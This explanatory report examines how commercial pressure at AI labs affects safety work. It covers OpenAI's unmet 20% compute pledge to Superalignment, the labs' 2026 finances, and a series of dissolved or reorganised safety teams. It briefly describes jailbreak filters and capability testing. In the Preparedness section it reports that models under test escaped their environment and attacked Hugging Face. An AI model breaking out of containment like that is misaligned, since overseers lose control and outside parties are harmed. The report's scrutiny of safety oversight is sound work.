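# Safety Work with Invisible Returns under Commercial Pressure at AI Labs

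## What is safety work with invisible returns, and how do AI labs pay for it?

AI safety work is an AI company's effort to prevent harm from its own systems, whether the harm comes from misuse or from behavior the developers did not intend. The companies that develop the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called labs, though they are now also very large businesses. Some of their safety work has visible results. Much of the rest has invisible returns, meaning that success is an event that does not happen, or a benefit so distant that nobody can credit it to the people who did the work.

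Every industry does preventive work, such as maintenance, inspection, risk assessment and emergency planning. Its returns are hard to see because a year without an accident looks much the same whether the inspectors were good or the plant was lucky. Preventive work at AI labs is unusual mainly because of the conditions around it. The labs pay for it out of the same funds as their products and run it on the same machines, while sales grow several times over within a year and rivals release new models every few months.

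### From filters to alignment research

The most visible safety work at a lab blocks misuse. A typical task is to train a filter, a separate model that monitors users' requests and the main model's answers and cuts off an answer that starts to explain, say, how to make a nerve agent. Users try to get past these filters with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a model break its rules, and engineers can count how many succeed. In Anthropic's early evaluation of its Constitutional Classifiers filter, the success rate of jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%, according to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). The filter also used a meaningful amount of computing power and refused some harmless requests. Almost as soon as the filter is running, a manager can weigh these drawbacks against the misuse it blocks.

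Most labs have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The tests happen before a release. For example, a tester might give the unreleased model a mock-up of a company's computer network, switch off the model's safeguards and see whether it can break in unaided. If it fails, the release goes ahead and nothing visible has happened. If it succeeds, the visible result is a delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its next model in early August 2026 because the model's hacking ability had reached what the company called a critical threshold. OpenAI disputes the article's headline. People at the company could roughly estimate the sales lost to a few weeks' delay, but not the value of preventing any attacks the delay may have stopped.

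Alignment research on future systems, which aims to make AI much stronger than today's do what people intend, takes the longest to bring a benefit. In one kind of experiment, a small, weak model grades a large model's answers, as a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than they are. Researchers then measure how much of the large model's ability survives the poor grading. If the method works, its real use comes years later, when a lab applies it to a system whose work no person can check directly. Even then, good behaviour would prove little, since the system might have behaved well without the method. Researchers publish what they learn along the way, but they may never be able to demonstrate the benefit itself.

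This sorting is rough. When a filter blocks a user who would have built a weapon, its most important success, the logs look the same as when it blocks someone who was only being provocative. And some alignment research improves a product the same year. The visibility and delay of returns vary between individual pieces of work, so a team's name is a poor guide to them.

### Staff, standing and compute

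Safety research needs people who understand how large models learn, and those people can usually get jobs making models more capable instead, at the same lab or a rival. Labs also hire safety staff from each other. The Next Web reported that OpenAI recruited Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to run its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks.

The people doing this work also need a say in release decisions. Even an excellent test may change nothing if whoever schedules the launch can ignore it. Some teams may have stop authority, a recognised power to delay or block a release or a training run, while others may only have a seat at the meeting. Outsiders often cannot tell which a team has. When OpenAI slowed its model in August, it did not say who had made the decision.

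Safety work also needs compute, the computing power that AI research and AI products both depend on. Most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Alignment researchers have to train and retrain large models because a finding on a small model may not hold for a large one. Testers use compute because a model may need many long attempts at the same network. A filter uses a little on every request.

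Compute is the hardest of these needs to meet, because a chip running a safety experiment could instead train the next model or serve a paying customer. A lab can reassign a chip about as fast as somebody can edit a queue. Staff are only partly interchangeable, since an alignment researcher can't quickly move into sales. Anthropic has spent years on software that spreads its work over several makes of chip at several cloud providers, as Forlini described in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). The software saves money and presumably also leaves fewer chips tied to any single purpose.

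A lab also can't buy enough compute for everyone. In the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic called the market for compute "intensely competitive". Its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also its investors, customers and competitors, and Anthropic warned that they might put their own needs first. Compute was its largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

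How a lab divides its compute is harder to find out. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models and $2.4 billion to serve customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Neither figure shows safety research separately. It is probably included in the larger one. If so, an alignment team competes for chips mostly with the training of the next model and only indirectly with customers. The scarcity of chips is also why OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research attracted so much attention.

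### The labs' finances in late 2026

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its revenue for July to September was $17 billion, about twelve times the figure a year earlier, according to an updated filing from the start of that month that Nolan (2026) covered in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. But quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%, and an operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blamed compute bought under short-term contracts, which cost far more than compute under multi-year deals. It also cited $2 billion of non-cash charges for a scheme that matches employees' donations.

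Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion in future spending, most of it for compute and infrastructure. Kahn noted that it owes much of its cloud bill even if its customers use little, while many of those customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet these obligations.

Anthropic still had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it was profitable on the adjusted measure that leaves out share-based pay and the donation charges. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the original prospectus, warns investors on its cover that the company is a public benefit corporation. This legal form obliges it to balance their financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated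 purpose of developing AI responsibly, but it doesn't set how much the company must spend on safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the company may be willing to spend more on safety than the prospectus suggests, and its new shareholders have had less warning of this than they might have.

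OpenAI is under more obvious strain. It plans to list its shares in 2027. At the end of November 2026 its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, nearly 20% short of target, and it expected to burn $45 billion in cash over the year, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*. The compute bill it projected to investors rose from about $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in July, as Stan reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). By August the chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to cut back on what he called side quests and concentrate on the core ChatGPT business, The Next Web reported. OpenAI also shut down its video app, Sora.

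On 3 December the company's president, Greg Brockman, went further, telling staff in a memo seen by Bloomberg to weigh projects by "time-discounted revenue" and to plan six months ahead instead of two years. *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026) explained the phrase as the present value of future sales. The further away a sale is, the lower its present value. At an illustrative discount rate of 30% a year, a dollar of sales five years away counts as 27 cents now, and research that never leads to a sale counts as zero at any discount rate. Brockman also wrote that greater efficiency would let OpenAI put more compute "to revenue-generating purposes", which suggests that any spare chips would go there.

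In the memo, Brockman also told staff to resist pressures that get in the way of the company's mission. He kept room for long-term bets, such as AI drug development, and for investment in frontier reasoning models, though both drugs and reasoning models lead to something the company can sell. Altman had earlier given safety as the reason for delaying the listing. Yildirim quotes him in *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users* (2026) as saying that, as a private company, OpenAI could take decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". Altman also told Vanity Fair that if the share price drops after the listing, "then it falls", according to Dina (2026) in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*. Altman's remarks are statements of intent that predate the memo, and how much they mean will be clearer once OpenAI has a share price.

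OpenAI began as a nonprofit, but after a restructuring its nonprofit foundation holds 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft, as Gioino reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026). OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, argued that this would make it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. OpenAI said the wording had changed "to serve the same goal".

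Google is under pressure too, even though it can pay for AI out of its advertising business. It planned to spend up to $205 billion on capital projects in 2026, and in August it was months late with the most powerful version of its main model, Gemini. Its new head of AI, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was under pressure to show results quickly, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026).

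### Why the pressure reaches unpaid work first

A lab that misses a target has fewer ways to save money than its size suggests. It cannot easily get out of its compute contracts, and it will not willingly cut a product that brings in cash, but it can immediately reassign the chips and people it already has. Taking them from a product lowers revenue, which everyone sees in the next set of results, whereas taking them from alignment research makes those results look slightly better, and any harm comes later, perhaps under different managers. This can happen without anyone being hostile to safety, simply because several teams ask for the same chips and only some can attach a sales figure to the request.

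The effect of a bad quarter on safety work also depends on its cause. Anthropic's loss came partly from a shortage, with high demand and expensive extra compute, which is when a safety experiment looks most expensive. If demand fell instead, the lab would still owe money for chips that customers no longer used, so researchers might find it easier to get compute but harder to get funding for salaries. A safety team could lose out either way, but it would need protection for its compute in a shortage and for its salaries when demand fell.

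Labs do not always give in to commercial pressure. OpenAI slowed its August model while it was preparing to sell shares, even though its competitors were not waiting for it. This is one delay at one lab, so it is weak evidence for any broader claim.

### What it means for the work to be protected

The practical question is which arrangements, if any, keep this work going when it becomes expensive. Safety work counts as protected if it keeps its money, people, compute and influence after a bad quarter or a rival's launch. A promise made in a good year is weak evidence of protection, because it was easy to keep at the time.

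A safety team can lose one kind of support while keeping the others. It may keep its budget but lose the senior researchers who knew how to use it, have a compute allocation on paper but wait weeks for the chips, or go on writing careful assessments that no longer delay anything. Compute needs to be measured both as an amount and as a share of the lab's total. If the lab's total grows tenfold while the safety team's stays the same, the team's share falls by nine-tenths, and it may no longer be able to run experiments on models of the size the lab now builds.

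A lab's organisation chart is limited evidence of whether it still supports safety work. Labs have closed, merged and moved safety teams, and a closure can mean that the work stopped or that the same people now do it on other teams. Some work should also end, because it has succeeded or because the idea was bad. A change counts against a lab only if the work was still needed and the resources went elsewhere.

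## What happened to OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power?

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a research team that would work out how people could control superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than they are. OpenAI thought such AI might arrive within the decade. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years. OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" in its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). By the middle of May 2024 both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. People who worked with the team say it never received the promised compute.

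### What OpenAI promised

The team's plan needed an unusual amount of compute. OpenAI aligned its existing models largely by having people rate their answers, which stops working once the answers are too complicated for people to judge. The team wanted to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, test whether people could trust it, and then run many copies of it on the harder problem of aligning superintelligence. In the podcast episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike described this as turning compute into alignment. The team had about 20 people and expected perhaps 30 by the end of the year. Leike doubted that it would pass 100 within the four years, since he expected the copies to do most of the work.

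When Filan asked why OpenAI had chosen 20%, Leike said the figure had to be large enough to show OpenAI was serious, but that a much larger one would make people doubt whether the company could still train leading models. He thought it was the largest single investment anyone had made in alignment, and plausibly larger than all the others combined.

The announcement contains two versions of the promise. In the summary at the top, OpenAI promises the compute "to this effort", right after mentioning the new team. Further down, it promises the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and adds that it expects many teams to contribute. Leike took the broader view in August 2023, when he told Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast that the compute was "not necessarily for this particular team". Another group might use most of the chips to scale up a method that the team had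 invented.

He also told Wiblin that "secured" meant everything OpenAI had access to at the time plus everything it had ordered, so compute it bought later did not count. Many people missed this limit. The South China Morning Post presented the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, and Wiblin introduced the interview by saying that OpenAI was giving the project over 20% of its computational resources.

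One of Wiblin's listeners asked whether a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute would look small beside what the company would own later. Leike thought the promise should instead be compared with OpenAI's earlier spending on alignment, which it exceeded by much more than a factor of three. When Filan asked whether the team would keep the same proportion as new chips arrived, Leike said it depended on how things went, but he was fairly confident that the team would get more if it had a good plan.

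### What the team received

The first detailed account was Kahn's (2024) Fortune article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, which drew on half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said that OpenAI never set the promised compute aside. The team got its chips through the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and received far less than the promised 20%.

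Between budget meetings, OpenAI's researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects. According to the same sources, executives routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests, even though the team had far less than the promised amount. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

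The team still produced research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one as a stand-in for human supervision, the setup described in the previous section. One source told Kahn that the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Sam Altman in The New Yorker, which Semafor covered in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes the passages about compute in *OpenAI #16* (2026). Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it actually received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. (Tech Brew's summary of the investigation incorrectly says all of it was.) The researchers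 believed that OpenAI was saving the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic.

Older chips are generally slower, so a team's share of chips can overstate its share of computing power. If the 1–2% is a share of chips, and the old ones ran at half the average speed, the team had 0.5–1% of the computing power. Farrow and Marantz's sources may have already adjusted for this, but the quoted passages don't make that clear.

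Fortune's sources and The New Yorker's agree on the main point, though some may be the same people. Kahn explains that most were anonymous because OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it, and could take back their vested shares if they did. Altman said he had not known about the share provision and was embarrassed by it, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its exit paperwork.

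Kahn does not report how often other teams' flex requests failed. Chips were scarce across the company, so some of the refusals may have had nothing to do with safety. But the promise was supposed to help in a general shortage, and the team seems to have had no priority over other teams. The team may also have been unable to use 20% in its first year. Leike had told Filan that it might need much less, and that it still had to work out how to use the compute well. Even so, the refused requests suggest that it could have used more than it got.

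### The board crisis and the end of the team

In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted to fire him and told him the news. The staff rebelled, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the firing, and he left the board. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever never came back to work and had no role in directing the team after that month, despite reports that he was leading it remotely.

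Five sources said that the team found it harder to get compute after the crisis in November. One disagreed, saying that the problems went back to the team's beginning in July. If the shortage began in November, it may have resulted from Sutskever's fall, and perhaps from resentment towards him. If it began in July, OpenAI was failing to deliver while one of its most senior people was running the team and sitting on the board. Both accounts could be partly true, if there was a shortage from the start that got worse once he had gone. Murati's remark that the promise had never been realistic fits the earlier date better.

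In *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024), Mowshowitz lists seven safety researchers who left OpenAI within about six months, including Sutskever and Leike. OpenAI fired two of the seven, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024, saying they had leaked confidential information. Aschenbrenner had contributed to the Superalignment announcement.

Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024. He spoke warmly of the company and said he was confident it would build safe AI. Leike also resigned and explained why in a series of posts on 17 May. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the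 wind" for months. The team had sometimes struggled for compute, he said, and the research was getting harder to do, but he did not mention the 20%. He wanted much more of the company's effort to go into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security and monitoring.

OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. It said the work would continue across OpenAI. The team had therefore grown slightly since OpenAI announced it, but its compute had stayed far below the promised amount. Anyone judging the team by its headcount would have thought it was doing fairly well until its last week.

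Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike the next day, thanking him and writing that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". Axios, in *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, also quotes them accepting that releases might be delayed if a model had not yet met the company's safety standard. They did not answer his complaint about compute. Kahn took their reply to mean that OpenAI would put more emphasis on testing the models it was developing and less on theoretical work to make future ones safe. That shift would favour work with quicker returns than Superalignment's.

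### How much is 20%?

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year. It could also have meant 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth.

An example with round numbers shows the difference. If the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 is 100 units, the promise is worth 20 units, or 5 a year when spread evenly over four years. The example also assumes, purely for illustration, that the company's total compute triples every year.

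| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total compute, in units | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 |
| Share if safety gets 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Share if safety gets 1 unit a year, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Share if safety gets 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |

The last row treats the promise as reserving a fifth of the 2023 chips for all four years. Even on this generous reading, the share ends below 1%. Press coverage implied a fifth of all the computing power OpenAI owned each year, which would come to 800 units over the period. That is 40 times the 20 units in the narrow reading, so two people could both talk about "the 20%" and mean very different amounts.

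Tripling turned out to be close to the real rate. OpenAI has since reported that its compute, measured by the electrical power it draws, was 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Newer chips also do more work for the same power. Taking this into account, the research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. At that rate, 5 units would fall from 5% of the total in the first year to less than 0.1% in the fourth, even if OpenAI kept its promise in full.

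According to the people involved, the team did not get even this much. Its reported share of 1–2% is well below the 5% that an even split gives for the first year, the only one in which the team existed. The gap is a little less certain than it looks, because OpenAI's total was growing quickly. If the four people were comparing the team's compute with a total that had already reached 300 units, 2% would be 6 units a year, just enough to match an even split. But all of Kahn's sources said that the team never got close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the old chips would provide less compute than the same number of newer ones.

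If OpenAI meant to provide most of the compute in the final year, the promise is harder to test, because OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep it. That schedule would also have been a reasonable research plan. Leike told Filan that he hoped to know after two years which techniques to use, and to have the automated researcher mostly finished after three. The heaviest use of compute would come after that. Outsiders could not have told a planned slow start from a broken promise. But according to The New Yorker, Murati told Leike that the promise had never been realistic. If the compute had been on its way, she could have told him to wait.

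She may have had a point about its size. OpenAI also needs compute to serve its users, and Epoch AI estimates that research and training used about half of its compute in 2025 and a larger share in 2024. If research had 60 of the 100 units in the first year (again an illustration), giving the team 20 at once would have taken a third of all research compute for about 25 people. Giving it 5 units would have taken a twelfth. That is still a lot for so small a team, but it is much easier to imagine a lab agreeing to it.

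### OpenAI's later account

In the summer of 2024, five US senators sent Altman a letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz. They asked whether OpenAI would honour the 20% commitment and, if not, what percentage of its computing resources it was giving to AI safety research. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered that OpenAI was still upholding the commitment, and that it covered several years and had always applied to safety work across the company. He did not say how much of the promised compute OpenAI had used so far. On 1 August Altman wrote, in a post that NDTV reproduced, that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company".

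OpenAI is right that the promise was never only for one team, and both the announcement and Leike's interview with Wiblin support this. Other teams may have spent compute on the same problem, so the 1–2% figure does not show whether the company as a whole is keeping its promise.

But OpenAI made the original promise for work on aligning superintelligence, which it described in 2023 as an addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. "Safety efforts" is a much wider category. It could include a filter that runs on every user request, which any lab with a large product would need anyway. If such filters count, OpenAI's safety compute grows with its sales, and the company could spend a high percentage of its compute on safety without doing any research on superintelligence.

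Altman's version also omits "secured to date". Taken literally, it would commit OpenAI to spending a fifth of all its compute, far more than it promised in 2023, on a much less specific purpose. He probably meant to restate the old promise in fewer words, but its meaning was now less clear than when it was announced a year earlier.

### What the promise lacked

OpenAI could have prevented most of this confusion by adding one sentence that specified a unit and a schedule. Without a unit, nobody could say whether a fifth of the compute meant a fifth of the chips, of the hours they ran or of the money spent on them. Promising a number of hours on a named type of chip would have settled this and kept OpenAI from meeting the target with its oldest cluster. If OpenAI had also promised a certain amount by June 2024, the team could have cited that amount in each quarterly budget meeting. Without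 a schedule, the company could refuse every request and still intend, in principle, to deliver later.

OpenAI also did not name anyone who had to find the promised chips. In practice, executives such as McGrew and Murati made the decisions, and they had other uses for the same chips. Nobody seems to have had the job of making sure that the 20% was delivered.

Regular public reporting on the compute might have exposed the shortfall while the team still existed. OpenAI published no such reports, so outsiders learned about the shortfall from Leike's posts and Kahn's article, too late to help the team. The senators then had to ask OpenAI for a percentage and did not get one.

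OpenAI faced no set penalty for breaking the promise. Leike had told Wiblin that nobody forced OpenAI to make the commitment, which he offered as a sign that the company was serious. It also meant that nobody could force OpenAI to keep it. The company got some of the benefit straight away. Leike told The New Yorker that the effort had been "a pretty effective retention tool". The damage to its reputation came ten months later, when the resignations and bad press embarrassed the company but did not restore the computing power.

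Because so little was in writing, the team depended on someone powerful to argue for it. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough political capital to do this successfully. He lost that standing in a fight over who should run the company. A fixed quota might have survived his loss of influence, because Leike could have cited it himself. Executives who thought the promise unrealistic might have rewritten the quota too, but they would have had to do so openly.

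## Which safety teams have been dissolved, merged or moved?

OpenAI replaced its trust and safety division with three teams in 2023, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). The division's head, Dave Willner, had stepped down that July, and the company had given up looking for a successor. Safety Systems would work on releasing current models safely, Superalignment would work on AI that surpasses people, and Preparedness would assess how dangerous each new model was.

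OpenAI folded its Superalignment team into its wider research in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024). In July 2026 it put its safety staff under a research vice-president, and within weeks the head of Preparedness had left the role. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, which OpenAI denies. The company also closed two other groups, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. Google moved some of its responsible-AI staff into its main AI lab in 2024 and moved a team of about 90 out of that lab in 2026. Twitter, Microsoft and Meta had already cut or broken up similar teams.

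| Team | Date | Size | What the company did | Where the people went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, machine-learning ethics | November 2022 | Small | Laid off all but one | Out of the company |
| Microsoft, ethics and society | October 2022 to March 2023 | About 30 at its peak | Transferred most, then laid off the last seven or so | Other teams, then out |
| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023 | Unknown | Split up | Mostly generative AI products |
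| Google, Responsible AI teams in Research | April 2024 | Unknown | Moved | Google DeepMind |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Unknown | Disbanded | Chief economist's group and other teams |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Early 2026 | Seven | Disbanded | Other teams |
| OpenAI, safety teams | July 2026 | Unknown | Put under a vice-president of research and safety | Stayed, apart from the head |
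| OpenAI, Preparedness | End of July 2026 | Unknown | Disputed | Risk leads report to the head of safety |
| Google, AI responsibility team | Early September 2026 | About 90 | Moved out of DeepMind | Global affairs |

### AGI Readiness

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team studied what the company and the world would need to have in place before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the labs' name for AI that can do most of the work people do. The team's head, Miles Brundage, advised the executives and the board. He had worked at OpenAI for more than six years and had run policy research before leading this team.

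In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage credits the teams he led with starting OpenAI's external red-teaming programme, in which outside experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. They also drove the first several system cards, which describe a new model's risks and how OpenAI tested for them. By 2024, though, much of their output was research papers and advice that executives could ignore.

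Brundage announced in October 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI, and wrote that it was hard to say which of his reasons mattered most. He didn't have time there for some of the research he wanted to do, and the opportunity costs had "become very high". He thought a company could reasonably set some limits on what its staff published, and had helped to write OpenAI's, but "for me the constraints have become too much". He also wanted to be less biased, and to be seen as less biased, because he thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. And he felt he had "done much of what I set out to do", and had already told the executives and the board where he saw gaps.

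In the best-known line of his post, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. He immediately added that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial, and that being on track to be ready in time was a separate question. He encouraged people to work at OpenAI and was glad that it was putting more into safety culture. Taken at face value, the post shows that he left on good terms and wanted to say more than a company would let him.

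Brundage's post may not fully explain his departure. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reports that his job had shrunk. He had worked on safety testing methods and current governance questions, but as OpenAI hired senior people from politics and government, he was left with only AGI. His economics researchers had just moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist. Meyer suggests that this may have been the final straw, but that is a guess, since Brundage does not mention it in the post and did not respond to Fortune's questions. The post's friendly tone is also weak evidence, because Sam Altman was among those who commented on drafts and OpenAI had offered Brundage funding, computing credits and early access to models for his next job. He had not decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or appear to.

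OpenAI closed the team as Brundage left. The economics researchers, under Pamela Mishkin, stayed with Chatterji, and the company spread everyone else across other teams. Brundage arranged to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a new team that Josh Achiam was building. In its statement to Fortune, OpenAI wished Brundage well but gave no reason for closing the team.

Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who had worked with Brundage, resigned soon afterwards. She told colleagues she could not see where at OpenAI she would continue her kind of research, which included policy on dangerous-capability tests and whether AI systems might be sentient. She was grateful that OpenAI had supported such work at all.

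### Mission Alignment

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team promoted the company's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Its name can be misread, and some coverage treated it as a team that aligned AI models. Altman announced the team on 25 September 2024, the day Mira Murati said she was leaving. According to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*, OpenAI called it "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the mission and the effects of AI.

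Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* made the team's end public in February 2026. In the preceding weeks, OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist", to study how the world would change in response to AI. A spokesperson attributed the change to the routine reorganisations of a fast-moving company. The spokesperson said the former members were doing similar work in their new jobs, but could not say exactly where.

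One widely copied article, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, describes the group by quoting a job advert for OpenAI's "Alignment team". That advert is for technical research on making AI follow human intent, even in "adversarial or high-stakes" situations. It probably refers to a different team, since the mission alignment team was seven people who explained the mission to others and would have had little use for such research or the chips it needs.

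Mission Alignment was a much smaller loss than Superalignment. It was not trying to solve a technical problem, OpenAI had not promised it a share of its compute, and its members could explain the company's mission from almost any other team. But the projects it had inherited from AGI Readiness had now lost their team twice in about 16 months, and OpenAI has not said who took them on, if anyone did. Achiam had left the company by August, so he was chief futurist for at most six months after the team ended.

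### Safety under a research vice-president

OpenAI made a bigger change in July 2026, this time without closing a team. On 10 July Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving. He had joined the company in 2021 as a safety analyst. His responsibilities included aligning OpenAI's models, using written rules to score their answers during training, and testing for dangerous capabilities.

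According to Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026), chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title expanded to vice-president of research and safety, a new role. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent head.

It is unclear whether Heidecke left because of the merger or OpenAI merged the teams because he was leaving. In the opening paragraph of Stan's article, he leaves after the restructuring, but in the line under the headline, the restructuring follows his exit. If he objected to the merger, his departure is evidence about the merger. If he had already decided to go, Chen may just have used the vacancy to reorganize the teams. Knowing Heidecke's reasons would help establish which happened, since the order of events alone is not enough.

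As far as anyone has reported, the safety researchers kept their jobs and projects, but the person above them changed. Glaese is now responsible for both research and safety, so she may be the one who decides when a safety experiment and a research project need the same chips. That could help the safety teams, because she can order what a head of safety could only request. It also means that disagreements between research and safety may never reach anyone more senior.

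Stan counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

### The dispute over Preparedness

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had tested models for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to contain those risks. The newspaper said senior staff in existing teams had taken over this work, with different people responsible for biological risk and for hacking.

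The report attracted attention partly because OpenAI had already disclosed the sort of event that Preparedness existed to anticipate. In July the company said that models it was testing had escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

OpenAI gave two compatible reasons for the restructuring, only the second of which is about safety. The company described the change as part of a streamlining before the sale of its shares. Greg Brockman said that more capable models needed "more robust" safeguards and that the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", as quoted in CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

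On 18 August a company spokesperson denied the central claim, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the team had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. The spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim".

The news outlets that had repeated the story responded to the denial in different ways. Engadget's page is now titled *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and includes an apology for inaccurate information. Engadget understands that Dylan Scandinaro is no longer head of Preparedness and that nothing else about the team has changed. The Next Web left its article unchanged and added the denial above it. It admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn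 its report.

Most of the facts are undisputed. Scandinaro left the job after about five months but stayed at OpenAI, where he now studies what could happen if AI systems begin to improve themselves. Each main risk has its own leader. Nobody appears to have lost a job, although the body of Engadget's article still contains the phrase "staff cuts".

The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about whether the people responsible for these risks still make up a team. The Financial Times reports that they belong to several existing teams, while OpenAI says they belong to Preparedness. Both descriptions could be accurate if, for example, the biology lead sits among model developers and also reports to Jain. A fully separate team has its own head, budget and reporting line. Preparedness seems to have lost its own head, since OpenAI's statement names no successor to Scandinaro. Whether it still has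 a budget is not public.

OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework, the policy that shares the team's name. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classed its new model Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity under the framework, the first model it had put at that level. Somebody was therefore still running the tests and comparing the results with the thresholds. But this doesn't show which account is right, because staff spread across several teams could apply the framework as well as one team could.

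Some of the commentary adds little. Jan Leike repeated his complaint about shiny products to the Financial Times. He knows OpenAI well, but he left it for Anthropic, its main competitor. An unnamed source described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among staff that the company was not concentrating hard enough, but this anxiety may have been about the general turmoil. Business Insider counted 12 executives leaving OpenAI during the year, including people who ran sales and operations, and with that many departures a few were bound to come from safety.

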